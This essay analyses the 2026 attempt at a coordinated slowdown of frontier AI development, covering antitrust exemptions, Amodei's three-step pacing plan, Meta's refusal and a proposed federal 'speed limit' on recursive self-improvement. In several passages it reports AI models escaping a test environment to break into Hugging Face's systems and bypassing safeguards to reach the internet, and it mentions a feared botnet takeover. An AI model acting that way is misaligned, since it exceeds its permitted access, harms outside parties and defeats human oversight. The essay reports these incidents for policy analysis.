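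These answers are persuasive about sharing safety information but much less so about slowing down together. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about exchanging technical details of cyber threats. According to Mondaq, that statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A waiver limited to conversations might not cover a pause either. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

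The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some antitrust protection. It guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities can limit damages to actual losses. Joint safety testing would probably qualify, but a pause may not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. Felstead proposes amending it to cover pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

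Gold reported in September that senators had sought to put an AI antitrust exemption into the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The Justice Department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Guidance would protect companies less than a statute, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a later administration could change it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024.

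### The case against an exemption

Ferguson worries that regulation would keep new companies out while an exemption let established ones stop competing with each other. In August he had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would weaken that competition even if every participant was sincere. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under the protection of a waiver.

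Companies could also profit from a slowdown that made nobody safer. In the four-firm example, slowing costs each firm 5 in revenue and position. But a firm loses less position if its rivals slow too, and it can keep selling its existing models while saving the cost of training new ones. If a joint slowdown raised each firm's profit by 1, all four would want it whether or not their models were dangerous.

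A shared capability limit would let a small developer catch up with the leaders but never overtake them. Alaga and Schuett see a similar danger in their own scheme, where a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back rivals, and a lagging one might do so to catch up.

These are good reasons to refuse a general exemption, and Felstead opposes one too. They are weaker against a narrow exemption for pauses that follow a failed independent test, end on a fixed date and involve no discussion of prices or customers. A regulator would still have to check that the test measured danger and not just a competitor's lead.

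Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by making the pause a legal duty. It could also give a regulator a level of access to data centres that no rival would get. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

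## The attempt at a coordinated AI slowdown in 2026

Between July and December 2026, most of the leading AI developers said that the industry might have to slow down, and two of them did slow down for a while, but they never reached a joint agreement. Meta openly rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. It had little power to veto other companies' restraint, because hardly any of them had made promises that depended on Meta's participation.

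### The July letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were apparently looking for solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research.

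The open letter requested the ability to slow down later, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so people could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Amodei, Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment.

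OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for the tools or for its rivals. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. By 11 September, Altman had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

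### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the next day. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack worried him because he thought a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before AI became that capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

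He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
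3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second needed its competitors, and the third needed China.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a big qualification because Amodei wanted to slow the research itself, which withholding releases would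 not do. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated approach on 15 September. On 29 September, Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Signing it was consistent with Zuckerberg's position because each company carries out these checks on itself.

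On 3 December the signatories met officials at the White House to set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how its controls will keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for an independent board committee to have reviewed their compliance. None of these steps requires a company to slow its training or releases.

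### What each company had promised

OpenAI paused again in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

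Talks about a common approach continued. In October Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. On 22 November Pachocki proposed shared capability limits in a post that Davidmanheim (2026) quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

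| Date in 2026 | Statement or act | What kind of commitment it was |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees ask for tools to pace AI research | Endorsement |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses training and shelves a release | Unconditional act |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators | Unconditional act |
| September | Altman promises the same for OpenAI | Matching pledge |
| September | Musk and Hassabis support Amodei | Endorsement |
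| 15 September | Zuckerberg rejects coordination | Refusal |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Joint voluntary pledge |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposes common limits | Endorsement of a shared, risk-triggered commitment |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delay | Unconditional act |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman call for limits | Endorsement |

A matching pledge is a promise to do what a rival has already promised. Altman's took effect immediately and did not depend on Google or Meta, so neither could cancel it by refusing to join. None of the entries in the table is a conditional commitment.

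Anthropic came closest to a conditional commitment in June, when it said it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did. By November Amodei sounded less willing to pause. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so the other two would still count against stopping even if every developer in the world agreed to stop.

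thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects that he would not. Anthropic has kept the offer to slow down more clearly than the offer to stop. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told CNBC, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plans.

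A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used guessed probabilities to illustrate Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

OpenAI came close to arguing for a conditional commitment but did not offer one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.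 But a company could make that promise and carry on as before, as long as it believed it was still in control.

### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

Zuckerberg argued that liability already gave each developer a reason to be careful, and he pointed to Meta's own delay of Muse. Customers presumably give developers another reason, since few businesses want an agent that might break into somebody else's network. Zuckerberg also proposed reducing the danger by spending "the significant majority of compute" on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, ABC News reported.

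If he is right, a developer that wants to be careful doesn't need an agreement, and one that says it is waiting for its rivals is making excuses. Events that autumn partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a deal, though OpenAI complained about the cost.

Amodei addresses the liability argument in his November essay, though he does not name Zuckerberg in the passages that thezvi quotes. He wants to keep liability in full and add regulation, because he disagrees that liability is "enough alone to ensure safety". He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

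Liability can fail to deter a company from racing when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can gain $20 billion by racing, at a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage to society is $100 billion, five times the company's gain. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it races. Even the $5 billion figure assumes that a court would trace the damage to the right company and find it at fault.

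Customers have little power to restrain research they never see. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, so delaying their release would not have prevented the attack.

The suggestion about computing power addresses development more directly, and a company that followed it would probably be less dangerous in the way Amodei fears. But it sets only a share, so a company that uses 60 per cent of its computing power for customers could double its total and, without changing that share, double the amount it uses for research.

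### Did Meta's refusal end the slowdown?

No joint agreement followed the refusal, and developers kept releasing models. On 13 October, Fortune reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Zuckerberg had repeated his position. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company considering a costly slowdown would have had good reason to worry about both Zuckerberg's position and Google's releases.

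However, the releases are weak evidence that Meta's refusal mattered, because the companies that wanted to slow down were releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. Google's head of AI had endorsed pacing, so Google's releases don't show that it was following Meta either.

OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay both came after the refusal. If either company had made its restraint depend on Meta, it could have carried on as usual. Individual restraint therefore survived, but this is weaker evidence about the prospects for a joint deal, since OpenAI was responding to its own security incident. The October discussion of three industry proposals is better evidence, because the companies would hardly have kept working on proposals they thought Zuckerberg had already blocked.

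The slowdown may not have needed Meta in September. Alberto thought at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where danger depends on the most capable firm, a laggard's refusal does little harm until it catches up. The leaders could have started without Meta and asked it to join later. But if Fortune was right about Meta's progress, they would soon have needed it to join.

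Suppose that Zuckerberg had said yes. Several other obstacles would have remained.

- The Trump administration opposed a slowdown. Trump's answer to Amodei was that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Amodei's second step needed some government support, and his third needed the government to lead.
- Antitrust law made it risky for competitors even to negotiate a joint limit, and the government had not granted the waiver that Amodei wanted.
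- Chinese developers were outside any American deal. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.
- Every company had commercial reasons to continue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest stock market listing in history.

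Competition from China is mainly a reason against a long slowdown. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up roughly 12 to 23 per cent of it. American companies could have delayed briefly together without losing their lead, and Anthropic did delay by itself. Freedom Bunker reports a much smaller gap on one index, where a Chinese model released in November was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but a gap in scores doesn't show how many months it would take to close.

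Every company had commercial reasons not to slow down, including the ones that did. Those reasons help explain why their pauses were short, and why they preferred to endorse a slowdown rather than offer terms for one.

The administration's opposition and antitrust law were probably the main obstacles, because they hindered a deal even among willing companies. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all spoken in favour of pacing, and the three companies could have started with an agreement among themselves. Meta's signature would not have made that agreement legal. Government approval might have let the three begin without Meta, although they would still have had to agree on what to limit and how to check it. Meta's refusal made a joint slowdown less likely, but the claim that it ended one is overstated.

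### Why Amodei turned to Congress

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in September Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers worked, because passing laws takes time. By the end of November he was arguing that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News. A law would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, and companies could obey it without making an agreement that antitrust law forbids.

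He outlined five principles for it:

- Companies would assess risks before each frontier training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed independent testers would examine models, and the regulator could block a dangerous release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
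- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
- The law would also pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic presents its own training delay as a voluntary first step towards this.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and that safety research is exempt.

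The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the model makes research *s* times as fast as before, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, measured at the faster speed. If the model doubles the speed, a 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back 7. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the setback from a 90-day wait is 81 days. The rule therefore slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

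In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before with AI's help, so Anthropic would already have to give something up to comply with the limit. The rule would be hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders could immediately use it for research.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks that a company that complies should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, which would preserve the incentive that Zuckerberg relies on.

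A law would bind Meta without its consent, but the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing, so the prospects for a law may improve in 2027. It still wouldn't cover Chinese developers.

### The charge that the rules serve incumbents

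Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Other critics quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of presenting a missed schedule as restraint and asking lawmakers to make its competitors wait.

These critics have a point about fixed costs. Licensed tests, risk reports and resident evaluators might cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A start-up would avoid these costs while it stayed well behind the frontier, but would have to pay them just as it began to compete with the leaders.

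The waiting period could have the opposite effect. Anthropic applies its own version only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, the wait would fall mainly on whichever company was ahead, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so 60 to 90 days is a large part of any lead. Whether such a rule helped or hurt Anthropic would depend on whether it was behind or ahead at the time.

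Freedom Bunker itself reports evidence relevant to the accusation about the missed schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of a deliberate delay than an essay is. It doesn't rule out other reasons for the delay, or the possibility that Anthropic lost little by it.

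Le Pogam also worried about the regulator, arguing that Amodei's plan concentrates on making AI trustworthy and contains little about the officials who could block it. This is a serious objection to any agency with that power, especially when companies stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from its decisions.

thezvi criticised the same principles for being too weak. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta, xAI or Anthropic itself could not game. He also writes that developers are already giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November findings. If the law left companies that much discretion, smaller developers would bear the cost of the rules without the public getting much safety in return.
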